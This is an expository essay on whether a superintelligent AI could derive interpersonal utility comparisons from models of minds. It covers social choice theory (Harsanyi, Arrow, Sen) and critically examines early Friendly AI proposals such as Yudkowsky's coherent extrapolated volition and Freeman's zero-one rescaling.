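# Whether a superintelligence could discover interpersonal utility comparisons by modeling minds

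## What it means to compare two people's gains

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement about how one person's well-being compares with another's, such as that Ann is worse off than Bo, or that Ann would gain more from a benefit than Bo would lose by giving it up. Most moral rules for weighing people's interests depend on such judgements, and so would a machine that acted on behalf of many people at once. Whether a superintelligent system could derive these comparisons from a sufficiently detailed model of human brains depends on what kind of thing they are. Social choice theorists, who study how to get from individual interests to a collective decision, have written a good deal about that question, nearly all of it without machines in mind.

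*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist John Harsanyi (2008), starts with someone who has a ticket to a Mozart concert, can't go, and wants to give it to a close friend. Suppose the candidates are Ann and Bo. The owner will surely consider which of them would enjoy the evening more. Everybody makes judgements like this, often with some confidence, but the grounds look thin on reflection because we have direct access to our own feelings and preferences and only indirect evidence about anyone else's. Many economists, including the very influential Lionel Robbins, concluded that the comparisons have no meaning at all.

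### Levels and units

Asking who would enjoy the concert more is different from asking who is happier. If Ann is miserable and finds Mozart boring, while Bo is cheerful and loves Mozart, then Ann is worse off but Bo gains more from the ticket.

A *level comparison* is a claim that one person is better off in some situation than another person is in the same or a different one. A *unit comparison* is a claim that one person's gain or loss is larger than another's. To write these down, we need a *utility function* for each person, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what the person prefers or how well off they are. If A(x) is Ann's number for outcome x and B(x) is Bo's, then A(x) > B(y) is a level comparison, and A(x) − A(y) > B(z) − B(w) is a unit comparison.

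Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give hard-to-deny examples of comparisons of both levels and units of well-being. Their example about levels is that the world today is better for either of them than the ancient world was for the average Roman slave. Their example about units is that a donor who gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region loses far less than the child's expected gain. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some such facts exist, and count it against a theory of well-being if it can't accommodate them.

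Different moral rules need different comparisons. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everybody's utilities, so it needs comparable units. It doesn't need comparable levels, because adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities raises every outcome's total by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Maximin ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person fares, so it needs comparable levels to identify that person, but it can ignore the size of gains. John Rawls built a theory of justice around this rule, though in later versions he identified the worst-off by their share of "primary goods", resources useful to anyone whatever their aims, instead of by utility.

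Some rules need more than comparisons of levels and units. Prioritarianism sums across people, as utilitarianism does, but gives a benefit extra weight when the recipient is badly off. One version sums the square roots of people's utilities. Suppose an unequal outcome gives two people utilities of 0 and 9, while an equal outcome gives them 4 each. The square roots sum to 3 and 4 respectively, so the rule favors the equal outcome. Adding 16 to every utility leaves all comparisons of levels and units unchanged, but the sums become 9 for the unequal outcome and about 8.94 for the equal one, so the rule now favors the unequal outcome. Prioritarianism therefore also needs a meaningful zero point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* accordingly pairs the rule with a stronger assumption than it requires for either maximin or the utilitarian sum. A crude count of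 the people below some line needs only the zero point.

Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts level comparisons must also accept unit comparisons, provided that differences between Ann's own numbers already mean something, and likewise for Bo. If Ann and Bo are equally well off in one situation, and equally well off again in a better one, then Ann's gain from moving between them must equal Bo's. That equality gives an *exchange rate* for converting Bo's units of utility into Ann's, which applies to every other gain and loss. Unit comparisons don't imply level comparisons, because an exchange rate alone doesn't fix Ann's zero point relative to Bo's.

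### Utility from gambles

Ordinary choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If Ann picks a concert over a film and the film over an evening at home, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her preferences, and so do 1000, 2, 1. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than this, and John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in a 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern.

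Suppose we assign 1 to Ann's favorite outcome, the concert, and 0 to her least favorite, the evening at home. We then offer her a choice between the film for certain and a lottery that yields the concert with probability p and the evening at home otherwise. She takes the film when p is low and the lottery when p is high, and at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is p = 0.7, the film's number is 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries, and the rankings must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, determines the person's choice. Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, must not change which one the person prefers. For such a person there is a utility function whose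 probability-weighted average, the expected utility, is always higher for the lottery the person prefers.

Differences between Ann's numbers now have a meaning in terms of what she would do. Her gain in going from w to x exceeds her gain in going from y to z, that is, A(x) − A(w) > A(z) − A(y), exactly when

½A(x) + ½A(y) > ½A(z) + ½A(w),

and Harsanyi reads the second inequality as a preference for a coin toss between x and y over a coin toss between z and w. In Ann's case the step from home to film (0.7) is bigger than the step from film to concert (0.3), and what this comes to is that she would rather have the film for certain than toss a coin between the concert and an evening at home.

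The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by a positive constant a and add any constant b, each lottery's expected utility goes from E to aE + b, so the lotteries keep their order. For example, if home is 20 and the concert is 120, the film comes out at 90, and the numbers predict the same choices. The steps from home to film and from film to concert are now 70 and 30, in the same proportion as before. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in their zeros and the size of their degrees, but we can line up those scales by putting both thermometers in the same ice water, whereas Ann's and Bo's choices give us no common reference for lining up theirs.

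Arrow and Rawls both objected that these numbers merely reflect a person's attitude to gambling, which they thought had no moral significance, and do not measure well-being at all. Greaves and Lederman note that Amartya Sen and John Weymark have also contested the step from ratios of such utilities to ratios of well-being, and that John Broome and Greaves have defended it. Even if that defense succeeds, it establishes ratios of well-being only within Ann's life and within Bo's, not between the two.

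### Ann and Bo

Suppose a decision affects both of them, with two possible outcomes, x and y. Ann prefers x and Bo prefers y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0.6** |
| Bo, numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Sum with Bo doubled** | **1** | **1.2** |

On the original numbers, the sum favors x. If we double Bo's numbers, the sum favors y, though neither person's choices have changed. Bo still prefers y. If he originally values a third outcome at 0.3, he is indifferent between it and an even chance of x or y. After the doubling, he values it at 0.6 and is still indifferent. Every choice Bo makes among lotteries would fit both sets of numbers equally well.

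What the choices leave out is one number. Call it k, the exchange rate that multiplies Bo's utilities before we add them to Ann's. Outcome x has the larger sum when k is below 5/3, and y when k is above it. A perfect predictor of everything Ann and Bo would choose for themselves would know both utility functions completely and would still not have k. (Harsanyi's own proposal for getting it, the extended utility function, is a single function common to everybody that takes a person's psychology as one of its inputs.)

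Maximin has the same problem because its ranking depends on where each person's zero point is set. With the original numbers, it ranks x and y equally, since the worst-off person has 0 in each. Adding 0.1 to all of Bo's numbers makes it rank x higher, because the worst-off person in x then has 0.1, while Ann still has 0 in y. Adding 0.1 to all of Ann's numbers instead makes it rank y higher. Neither shift changes anyone's choices or the utilitarian ranking.

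A rough estimate of k may be enough, as long as it falls clearly on one side of 5/3. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) observed that we have little difficulty accepting that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and that accepting this does not commit us to an exact conversion between every pair of people. The Ann and Bo case is harder because the stakes are close and nothing so far puts a bound on k.

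Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a few conditions that seem mild. The method must handle any combination of rankings, produce a complete and consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if the rankings are replaced with cardinal utility functions, in which differences are meaningful but each person has a private zero and unit, so one person's gains can't be compared with another's. Comparing people's levels of utility, to say who is better off, is enough to escape the impossibility even when the utilities are only ordinal.

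Surprisingly, all this extra information about each person does not help. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. The social ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities in x and y, so Bo contributes just two numbers. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying Bo's 0 and 0.6 by 825 and adding 5 gives 5 and 500. A rule that must ignore all such changes, made separately for each person, can therefore use only the fact that Bo prefers y, which is information Arrow had already allowed.

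Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers for societies of at least three people in which both levels and units of utility can be compared between people. It concerns rules that treat people impartially, approve any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, and avoid an extreme preference for inequality. Any such rule must either rank outcomes by total utility, except perhaps when totals are tied, or be leximin, the version of maximin that compares the next-worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off. So the facts about comparison, if there are any, settle much of what one might have expected a moral theory to settle.

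### What the numbers measure

Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following a division that Derek Parfit drew in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* still describes this division as standard, though it argues for a more expansive one. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them.

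The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard objection to each view. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experiences they liked, for life, and thought it would be a mistake to plug in. If he was right, well-being depends on more than how things feel. Rawls imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass, and many people doubt that satisfying this desire would be good for her. Critics of list theories object that anyone who draws up such a list is telling others what is good for them.

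The choice among these theories matters for comparison because they disagree about which facts determine well-being. Economists gradually moved from pleasure to preference partly because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure, particularly when comparing one person's with another's, while preferences show up in choices. But the move made comparison harder in one respect. According to Greaves and Lederman, on a preference theory all facts about well-being have to come from one ranking for each person, and the rankings are entirely separate, so nothing in Ann's refers to Bo's. Preference theorists usually count only the self-regarding preferences a person would have if rational and well informed. For example, a man who wants to leave home at six because he wrongly believes that leaving at half past would make him miss his train is not better off for leaving at six. Correcting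 for such mistakes improves each person's ranking but does not connect it to anyone else's.

A preference theorist can restore comparisons by declaring everybody equally well off when they get what they most want, and equally badly off when they get what they least want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives a reason to doubt that this is fair. The rule would count a modest person with a cheap diet and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off once each has their favorite meal.

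The sources seem to disagree about hedonism. The same entry treats pleasure as the harder case, since each person can experience only their own. Greaves and Lederman think hedonists are better placed than preference theorists because they can appeal to similarities between brain states. I think both can be right, since the entry is about how an observer could justify a comparison of pleasures, while Greaves and Lederman ask what could make one true.

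Better brain models might let a machine compare how much pleasure two people gain, if there are definite amounts of it to find. But if utility only represents each person's preferences, better models would not by themselves supply a rate for weighing one person's gains against another's, because the preferences don't contain one.

An objective list theorist can compare Ann with Bo by looking at their circumstances, and much of that takes no special insight into either mind. The comparison is harder when Ann has closer friendships and Bo knows more, because it then depends on how much friendship is worth how much knowledge. Even a complete description of both brains seems unlikely to settle that question.

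The theories can also give different answers about who is worse off, even with all the information each requires. Sen describes people who have come to terms with long deprivation, such as a destitute person without hope or a laborer under an exploitative employer. They take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what is feasible. Judged by pleasure or satisfied desire, such a person may be doing tolerably well, but Sen thinks that judgment is a poor guide to how deprived they are. He would instead compare people by their capabilities, the kinds of life they have reason to value and are actually free to lead. He expects these comparisons to be partial, often covering only the cases on which different points of view agree.

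## The assumption in early writing on Friendly AI

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others began to discuss how to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligent system that would act for the good of humanity. Such a system would often have to help one person at another's expense. Its designers would have to give it the exchange rate k, which Ann's and Bo's choices do not determine, or it would have to find k itself. Some people in these discussions assumed that it could find k if it had a detailed enough model of everyone's mind.

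Spelled out as an argument, the supposition has three premises:

1. A person's brain fixes how well off that person would be in any given situation.
2. A complete model of the brain would reveal how well off that is.
3. What such models reveal about different people comes on a single scale, so that Ann's numbers and Bo's can go into the same sum.

If all of this is true, an *extrapolator* would discover interpersonal comparisons through its ordinary work. An extrapolator is a superintelligent system that models people in detail and works out what they would want if better informed. Harsanyi made an earlier version of the argument using laws of psychology instead of brain models.

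One can accept the claims about brains and models and still reject the common scale. A model that perfectly predicts Ann's and Bo's choices contains both utility functions but not k, the number needed to put them on a common scale. But a brain model also contains a great deal that never shows up in choices, so someone who believes in the common scale can reply that k is somewhere in that additional information. Hardly anyone in the early discussions made that reply explicitly. Most of the effort went into finding out what a single person wants.

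### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of the period, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is a procedure for deciding what the machine should do. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. For example, Fred might want a diamond and ask for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is inside. If the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky. In harder cases, the machine would have to predict what Fred would think after a year of reflection or fifty more years of growing up. It might start from a complete readout of his brain state or from a rougher model of his mind. Yudkowsky hoped to define the question so exactly that the answer would be a matter of simple fact.

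Yudkowsky writes only a few sentences about weighing people against each other, but they require comparisons between people. He rejects a simple majority vote because a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Setting the confusion aside, the 10% can balance the 60% only if people in the minority care six times as much on average. That is a unit comparison, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to make it. He mentions that people may back their wishes with stronger emotions or with a more settled philosophy, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. A calm lifelong pacifist, for example, may have firmer convictions but milder feelings than a motorist enraged about parking.

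He also withdrew the passage, at least in part, before finishing the document. Two days after the first draft, he decided that these rules about strength of agreement belonged to one possible future society, and that the machine's first version might do without them. Elsewhere he describes extrapolated people voting, and imagines a prediction that between 78% and 82% of them would agree on some proposition. Counting votes this way doesn't require comparing how strongly people agree, because it assigns everyone the same weight.

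Two features of the plan narrow the gap. The machine is supposed to act only where people's wishes cohere, so it would leave many conflicts between Ann and Bo alone. Its first task is to work out what procedure people would want to replace the starting one, which would let an extrapolated humanity choose its own rule for weighing its members. But people's answers may conflict too, and they have to be combined somehow. Yudkowsky accepts that the starting procedure must be well defined before it can work anything out, so the programmers have to supply some rule for whose opinions count and how much.

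*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the website Arbital, repeats that a few strong preferences may outweigh many weak ones and adds a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom designed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence and can use most of it on the issue that matters most to it. Applied to people, the model measures the strength of a preference relative to a person's other concerns. If Ann cares about one issue and Bo cares just as passionately about ten, Ann has more influence than Bo on hers. No one has to find out which of them cares more, because both have the same total influence.

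In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that one version of this model goes badly wrong. In that version the delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and the rest consider that hell 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Even if every other dictator would create the heaven, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for the majority. They would do slightly better to give up the entire future in exchange for not being harmed. This kind of bargaining avoids comparing Ann's gains with Bo's, but the result depends heavily on what the designer chooses to happen if the delegates fail to agree.

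When two people want different juices and only one kind is available, Arbital recommends finding a juice that one of them likes and the other is lukewarm about, and using a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins. A machine that had discovered k would need the coin only to break a tie.

### Freeman's common scale

Tim Freeman was much more open about the problem. In 2007 he circulated a proposal called "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" and defended it on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence on which Yudkowsky was also active. Freeman's AI observes what people do and looks for simple explanations of all their behavior at once. Each explanation attributes beliefs, a state of mind and a utility function to every person. The AI therefore models minds, but it infers them from behavior and doesn't need to scan anyone's brain. The blogger Peter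 (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, found no clear explanation of how the inference would work, though he thought people at their best make moral judgments in roughly this way.

Wei Dai, another member of the list, raised the difficulty about Ann and Bo, that there is no obvious way to average two people's utilities when neither has a fixed scale. Freeman (2007) replied in *UCaRtMaAI paper* that in his design a utility is a whole number with a fixed number of bits. The range might be 0 to 1023, and an explanation that needs a larger number fails. His estimates of his own utility and Dai's would both use this range, so taking a weighted average is simple arithmetic.

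The limit rules out many rescalings, but not all. Ann's utilities for an evening at home, a film and a concert could be 0, 70 and 100, or 0, 700 and 1000. Both sets fit within the range and predict the same choices. To pick one, the AI must rely on its bias toward simple explanations, or on a further rule that everybody's utilities fill the whole range. Freeman wrote as though they do. He also acknowledged that the arithmetic is clear "once you assume" a maximum, so the scale was in the program before the AI had observed anybody.

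In the same message, Freeman gave a reason to think that such comparisons are possible. He wrote that he wanted to stay alive the next day, that Dai probably wanted to eat dinner that day, and that everyone would agree the first desire was greater. Since humans can make such judgments, he argued, there must be an algorithm for making them. He was relying on the Church-Turing thesis, which in the form he needed implies that a computer can do any information processing a human brain can.

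This is the closest thing to an explicit statement of the assumption in the early discussions. It establishes that if people reliably judge that a life outweighs a dinner, a good enough model of them will reproduce that judgment. But a program can reproduce our judgments without measuring anything, just as a program can predict which jokes people laugh at without having found a quantity of funniness. There would also be more than one such program. If Ann thinks she would gain more from the ticket and Bo thinks he would, a model of Ann and a model of Bo will give different answers. The argument also doesn't connect the algorithm that people supposedly run with the range from 0 to 1023, so that algorithm might yield quite different exchange rates.

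The proposal takes its name from a second set of numbers, which Freeman (2007) described in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*. The AI multiplies each person's gain by a "compassion" coefficient and each person's loss by a "respect" coefficient. If the two are equal, the AI will take money or even internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needs them slightly more, and people who are doing well would want to get rid of it. If respect is far larger than compassion, the AI will hardly act at all, because almost anything it does harms someone a little. Freeman guessed that a ratio of respect to compassion of about 10 might be right.

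Freeman suggested refining this guess by showing the AI videos of violent crimes, so that it could compare the victims' estimated losses with the attackers' estimated gains. The AI can only form this ratio if victims and attackers are already on a common scale, so the procedure doesn't measure how their utilities compare. He also chose the target for practical reasons. He wanted the highest ratio at which the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime, so that the vast majority of people would have nothing to fear from the AI.

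### Alice, Bob and the cookie

Freeman returned to the subject a few years later on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded, where he proposed that the AI maximize people's average utility. A skeptic asked how one adds two people's utilities, and Freeman answered, "They are numbers. Add them." Someone else pointed out that the air pressure in a room and the price of silver are also numbers. Freeman objected that this ignored his proposal to put everyone on one scale by letting each person's utility run from 0 to 1.

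This is the *zero-one rule*, which sets a person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Freeman described the worst as being tortured to death along with all your friends and relatives, and the best as getting everything you want. The skeptic was worried about people who care enormously about everything and become furious when they don't get their way. Freeman thought the rule would restrain them, because anyone who uses most of the scale on one desire has little left for others. He illustrated this with Alice, who is obsessed with cookies, and Bob, who is fairly normal but doesn't like Alice.

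| | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 | **1.8** |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 | **1.1** |
| No cookie, Alice lives | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| No cookie, Alice dies | 0.05 | 0.9 | **0.95** |

If the AI has a cookie to give, it gives it to Alice, by 1.8 to 1.1. If there is no cookie, it kills her, by 0.95 to 0.9, because her fixation takes up so much of her range that living without a cookie is worth only 0.05 more to her than dying, while ending Bob's irritation is worth 0.1 to him. Freeman himself presented this outcome as a consequence of his rule. He also noticed that Alice would accept strange gambles. An even chance of death or a cookie is worth 0.525 to her, while carrying on without a cookie is worth 0.1. She would risk death for any chance of a cookie better than 1 in 19.

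Her willingness to gamble is a fact about Alice, and a model of her mind might well discover it. The verdict that she should die needs something more. Let k once again be the exchange rate that multiplies Bob's utilities before we add them to Alice's. Killing her comes out ahead when

0.05 + 0.9k > 0.1 + 0.8k,

that is, when k is greater than 0.5. The zero-one rule sets k at 1, and so she dies. At k = 0.4 she lives, and every choice that either of them would make among lotteries is the same as before. (The cookie is less sensitive. Alice gets it as long as k is below 4.5.)

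The rule also makes Alice's survival depend on outcomes that nobody can bring about. Suppose Bob hears about an impossible outcome that he would rate at 3 on his old scale. It becomes his best outcome and takes the value 1, so his other values shrink to a third of what they were, and his 0.8 and 0.9 become about 0.27 and 0.30. The sums are then about 0.37 if Alice lives and 0.35 if she dies, so the AI spares her, although neither of them has changed their mind about whether she should live. This is especially awkward for an extrapolator, because part of its purpose is to work out what people would want if they knew about more possibilities.

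Freeman's 2007 coefficients would also have saved Alice. Measured from the situation where she is alive without a cookie, her loss of 0.05 is multiplied by 10 to give 0.5, which outweighs Bob's gain of 0.1. Any ratio above 2 would be enough. But then the decision depends on a ratio that Freeman picked so that people would tolerate the AI.

He supported the scale with one factual claim, that humans share an approximate worst outcome and an approximate best one, though he conceded that utilities can't be compared between arbitrary rational agents. The same words do describe these outcomes for everybody, but the rule also assumes that the modest eater and the caviar lover are equally well off when they get everything they want. A model of minds was supposed to discover whether they are. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended the same rule on other grounds, as the right way to compare how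 far people's preferences are satisfied.

### From behavior to brains

Behavior is a poor guide even to one person's utility function. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong proved that an agent's behavior does not uniquely determine what the agent wants and how it plans. Someone who always picks the film over the concert may prefer the film and choose well, or prefer the concert and choose as badly as possible. Both hypotheses predict the same choices in every setting, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

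In another LessWrong post, Yudkowsky described an AI that would take its values from the state of human brains. The AI might use nanotechnology to scan brains neuron by neuron, or infer their contents from behavior with superhuman precision. Readers wondered how anyone could confirm that a scan revealed a person's values more accurately than the person could describe them. One asked how to derive a utility function from a simulator that predicts everything a brain would do.

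Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that the brain has more than one system for valuing options. One repeats what worked before, while another plans toward goals using a model of the world. They tentatively suggest that people's choices may be inconsistent because these systems compete. The planning system on its own may contain a consistent, "hidden" utility function, which researchers might be able to extract directly.

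They mention the problem of comparing utility between people in half a sentence, among the difficulties for machines that judge actions by their consequences. They leave it out of their list of open questions about extrapolating values. They ask whose values to extrapolate and how far people's values would converge, but not how to weigh values that don't converge.

Suppose researchers found a hidden utility function in Ann's brain and another in Bo's. If each is only a consistent ranking of lotteries, doubling Bo's numbers leaves the ranking unchanged. Finding the numbers in neural tissue instead of inferring them from choices doesn't make them comparable, unless some quantity in the tissue means the same thing in both brains. The Arbital article comes close to suggesting such a quantity. It considers a person whose preferences among pizza toppings are circular, and one proposed remedy is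 to work out which slice they would enjoy most, using neurotransmitters to measure emotional intensity. If that worked within one person, it would be natural to try it on two, but the proposal covers only one.

The simplest way to get numbers out of a model of someone is to ask it. In *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, Dolores would have an AI build models of everyone, run them through each possible future, ask them how they are doing, and pick the future with the highest average. In the comments, Dolores suggested asking them how satisfied they are with their lives, in standard deviations from the average person. To answer correctly, each simulated person would have to know how their satisfaction compares with other people's, and they are in no better position to work that out than the AI is.

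A commenter replied that there is "no canonical way" to compare utilities between people, and so none to average them. When someone else suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range, the first commenter offered a counterexample. Two agents have the same preferences about everything they can affect, but one also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. If that desire takes up nine-tenths of that agent's range, its ordinary preferences must fit into the remaining tenth. The other agent's ordinary gains then count ten times as much, although the two behave identically. The commenter at first mistakenly thought the rule would favor the agent who cared about the stars.

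The same commenter proposed matching people's scales on a set of familiar outcomes instead. That would keep exotic wishes from distorting the scale, but someone would have to choose the set and assume that its contents matter equally to everyone.

### No objective way

Alex Mennen's LessWrong post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* explicitly states a problem that the assumption leaves out, which is that there is no objective way to decide how one person's utilities should be scaled against another's. In Mennen's example, your utilities for three states of the world, X, Y and Z, are 0, 1 and 3, and the only other person's are 0, 2000 and 1000. The sum favors Y. You object that the other person has inflated the numbers, which should be 0, 2 and 1, and with those numbers the sum favors Z. Mennen writes that anyone who builds a machine to satisfy people's preferences has to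 settle this dispute somehow.

Mennen tried rescaling each person's utilities so that their standard deviation is 1. This favors Z, by about 3.63 to 3.25. But if X turns out to be impossible, the rule produces a tie between Y and Z, even though X was the option both people liked least. With only two options, the rule makes the gap between them the same size for everybody, so any two people who disagree cancel out, even if one would lose their life and the other would lose a dinner.

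The difficulty also arises within one person. In another of Mennen's examples, you prefer C to B and B to A, but you think the step from A to C is equally likely to be twice or ten times as big as the step from A to B. You can take B for certain, or a gamble with a 20% chance of C and otherwise A. If we set A at 0 and B at 1 in both cases, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 1.2 against 1, but if we set A at 0 and C at 1, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 against 0.2. An extrapolator could easily face this choice. Yudkowsky expected that a person might predictably grow in several different directions, and to act for all of Fred's possible future selves, the machine would need exchange rates between their utilities.

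In the comments Mennen argued that if the machine and two people all maximize expected utility, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever both people do, then it must be maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Mennen linked to the literature on Harsanyi, who first proved a theorem of this kind. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and as Mennen put it, there's no such thing as an unweighted sum.

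By 2020 the point was familiar, but not to everyone. In *Comparing Utilities*, Habryka (2020) recommended a summary by AI alignment researcher Abram Demski of what bargaining theory and public choice offer on combining people's utilities. Demski called the point basic and said he was posting it because he had heard some alignment researchers get it wrong.

Meanwhile, research on how machines could learn human values has continued to focus on what a single person wants. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about far more than they could show by their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. He argues this is feasible because human values have a rational structure in which some values give rise to others. Knowing some of Ann's values, an AI could infer more of them by modeling how she reasons. He thinks the habit of representing people by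 simple utility functions has hidden this structure. If he is right, an extrapolator could learn what Ann and Bo value in much finer detail than their behavior reveals, but it would still need a reason to count one unit of Bo's utility as k units of Ann's.

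## Deriving comparisons from psychological laws

Half a century before Yudkowsky wrote about extrapolating volition, Harsanyi argued that scientific psychology could supply the missing exchange rate between people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he asked what logical basis people have for comparing one another's satisfactions, as they in fact do. He answered that the same psychological laws hold for everybody. He spelled this out in a 1977 book on rational behavior and gave a shorter version in the dictionary entry that opens with the Mozart ticket.

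### One function for everyone

Comparing Ann with Bo would be easy if they were psychologically alike. Bo could work out how well off Ann is by asking how well off he would be with what she has. Harsanyi calls everything a person has available, economic and otherwise, that person's position. The difficulty is that two people in the same position can get very different amounts of satisfaction from it. He deals with this in five steps:

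1. People get different utilities from the same position because they differ psychologically.
2. These differences have causes, such as genes, education and life experience. For each person, we can list the resulting psychological characteristics and call the list R.
3. If R includes everything that makes one person's utility function differ from another's, two people with the same R get the same utility from the same position.
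4. So there is a single function, V(A, R), which gives the utility of position A for anyone with characteristics R. Putting Ann's characteristics into it yields Ann's utility function, and putting Bo's in yields Bo's.
5. V expresses the laws of psychology, which science could in principle discover.

V is the *extended utility function*. To find out who would be better off with the ticket, we work out V for Ann's position and characteristics and for Bo's, and see which number is larger. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about the true form of V, so anybody making such a comparison uses a rough personal estimate of it. We should expect significant errors, particularly about people whose culture and social background are very different from our own. But he thinks these would be errors about a fact, like a bad guess at someone's age, and that the possibility of error doesn't make a comparison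 meaningless.

Which comparisons V would yield depends on whether its numbers are ordinal or cardinal. Arrow, who proposed a similar function, treated it as ordinal, so that it yields only level comparisons. Harsanyi treated it as cardinal and took it to yield unit comparisons too. On his reading, Ann's and Bo's numbers are already in the same units because they are values of one function, so there is no need to find k separately.

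He did see some limits. If a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from esoteric abstract art that leaves him cold despite his best efforts, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. The problem also comes from his limited evidence, so an observer who could inspect the admirers' brains might not have it.

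Harsanyi later described two ways of making the comparison in his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He says that we could in principle take a third-person view and infer both people's levels of satisfaction from the laws of human psychology. But our understanding of those laws is still far too poor for this, so in practice we have to take a first-person view and imagine being each of them, while setting our own attitudes aside as far as we can. He compares this task to that of a historian with strong political opinions who tries to be fair to the past.

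An extrapolator could take the third-person view. *The Homeless Observer* (Fontaine 2010) traces how Harsanyi's early work moved from empathetic understanding toward a distant observer whose knowledge can replace that of real people. If R describes Ann's brain down to the last synapse, Harsanyi's argument becomes the one about brain models. Step 3 then looks almost impossible to deny, because two people with identical brains would presumably make the same choices in the same circumstances.

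### The metaphysical problem and the psychological problem

In 1955 Harsanyi divided the difficulty of comparing satisfactions into two problems. Suppose that Ann and Bo would make the same choices in every situation, and that they smile, sigh and complain in exactly the same way. Ann could still conceivably feel everything twice as intensely as Bo does. Harsanyi called this the metaphysical problem and didn't consider it a serious one. He argued that when two people are alike in every respect we can observe, it is bad scientific method to suppose that they differ in some hidden respect, and he named this the principle of unwarranted differentiation. Without this principle, we would have no grounds for thinking that other people have minds.

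The psychological problem arises because people differ. If Ann prefers x to y and Bo prefers y to x, Ann may get more out of x than Bo does, or less out of y. If Bo groans louder than Ann at the dentist's, he may be in more pain, or he may just be less reserved. Harsanyi regarded these as empirical questions. Some people change from one type into another, for example by growing rich or losing their health, and can compare the two conditions from experience. Where nobody makes the change, he relied on general laws about how satisfaction depends on psychological variables.

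The extended utility function is meant to solve the psychological problem. The principle of unwarranted differentiation supports step 3 because it justifies giving the same number to people with the same R. But Ann and Bo have different characteristics, so comparing them depends on whether we can learn from psychology how the numbers for one R compare with the numbers for another.

### Kolm's fundamental preference

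The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm put the idea in terms of preferences in a 1972 book. John Rawls translates the passage in his essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Kolm reasons that if two people's preferences seem to differ, something must be making them differ. He proposes including this "something" in the object of the preferences, so that it is no longer one of the factors that shape them. The two people's preferences, defined this way, "are necessarily identical".

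Suppose Ann prefers tea and Bo prefers coffee, and they differ only because Ann grew up in a house where everyone drank tea. We could instead ask them to rank combinations of a drink and an upbringing, such as tea after a tea-drinking childhood and coffee after a tea-drinking childhood. According to Kolm, they will agree on this ranking. If we do the same with everything that causes people's preferences to differ, all the members of a society turn out to share what he calls a "fundamental preference". If the society is all of humanity, this preference describes human nature.

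Kolm credits the idea to Harsanyi and to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Arrow also adopted it. He suggested counting both the wine and the ability to enjoy it as goods, in which case everyone should have the same utility function.

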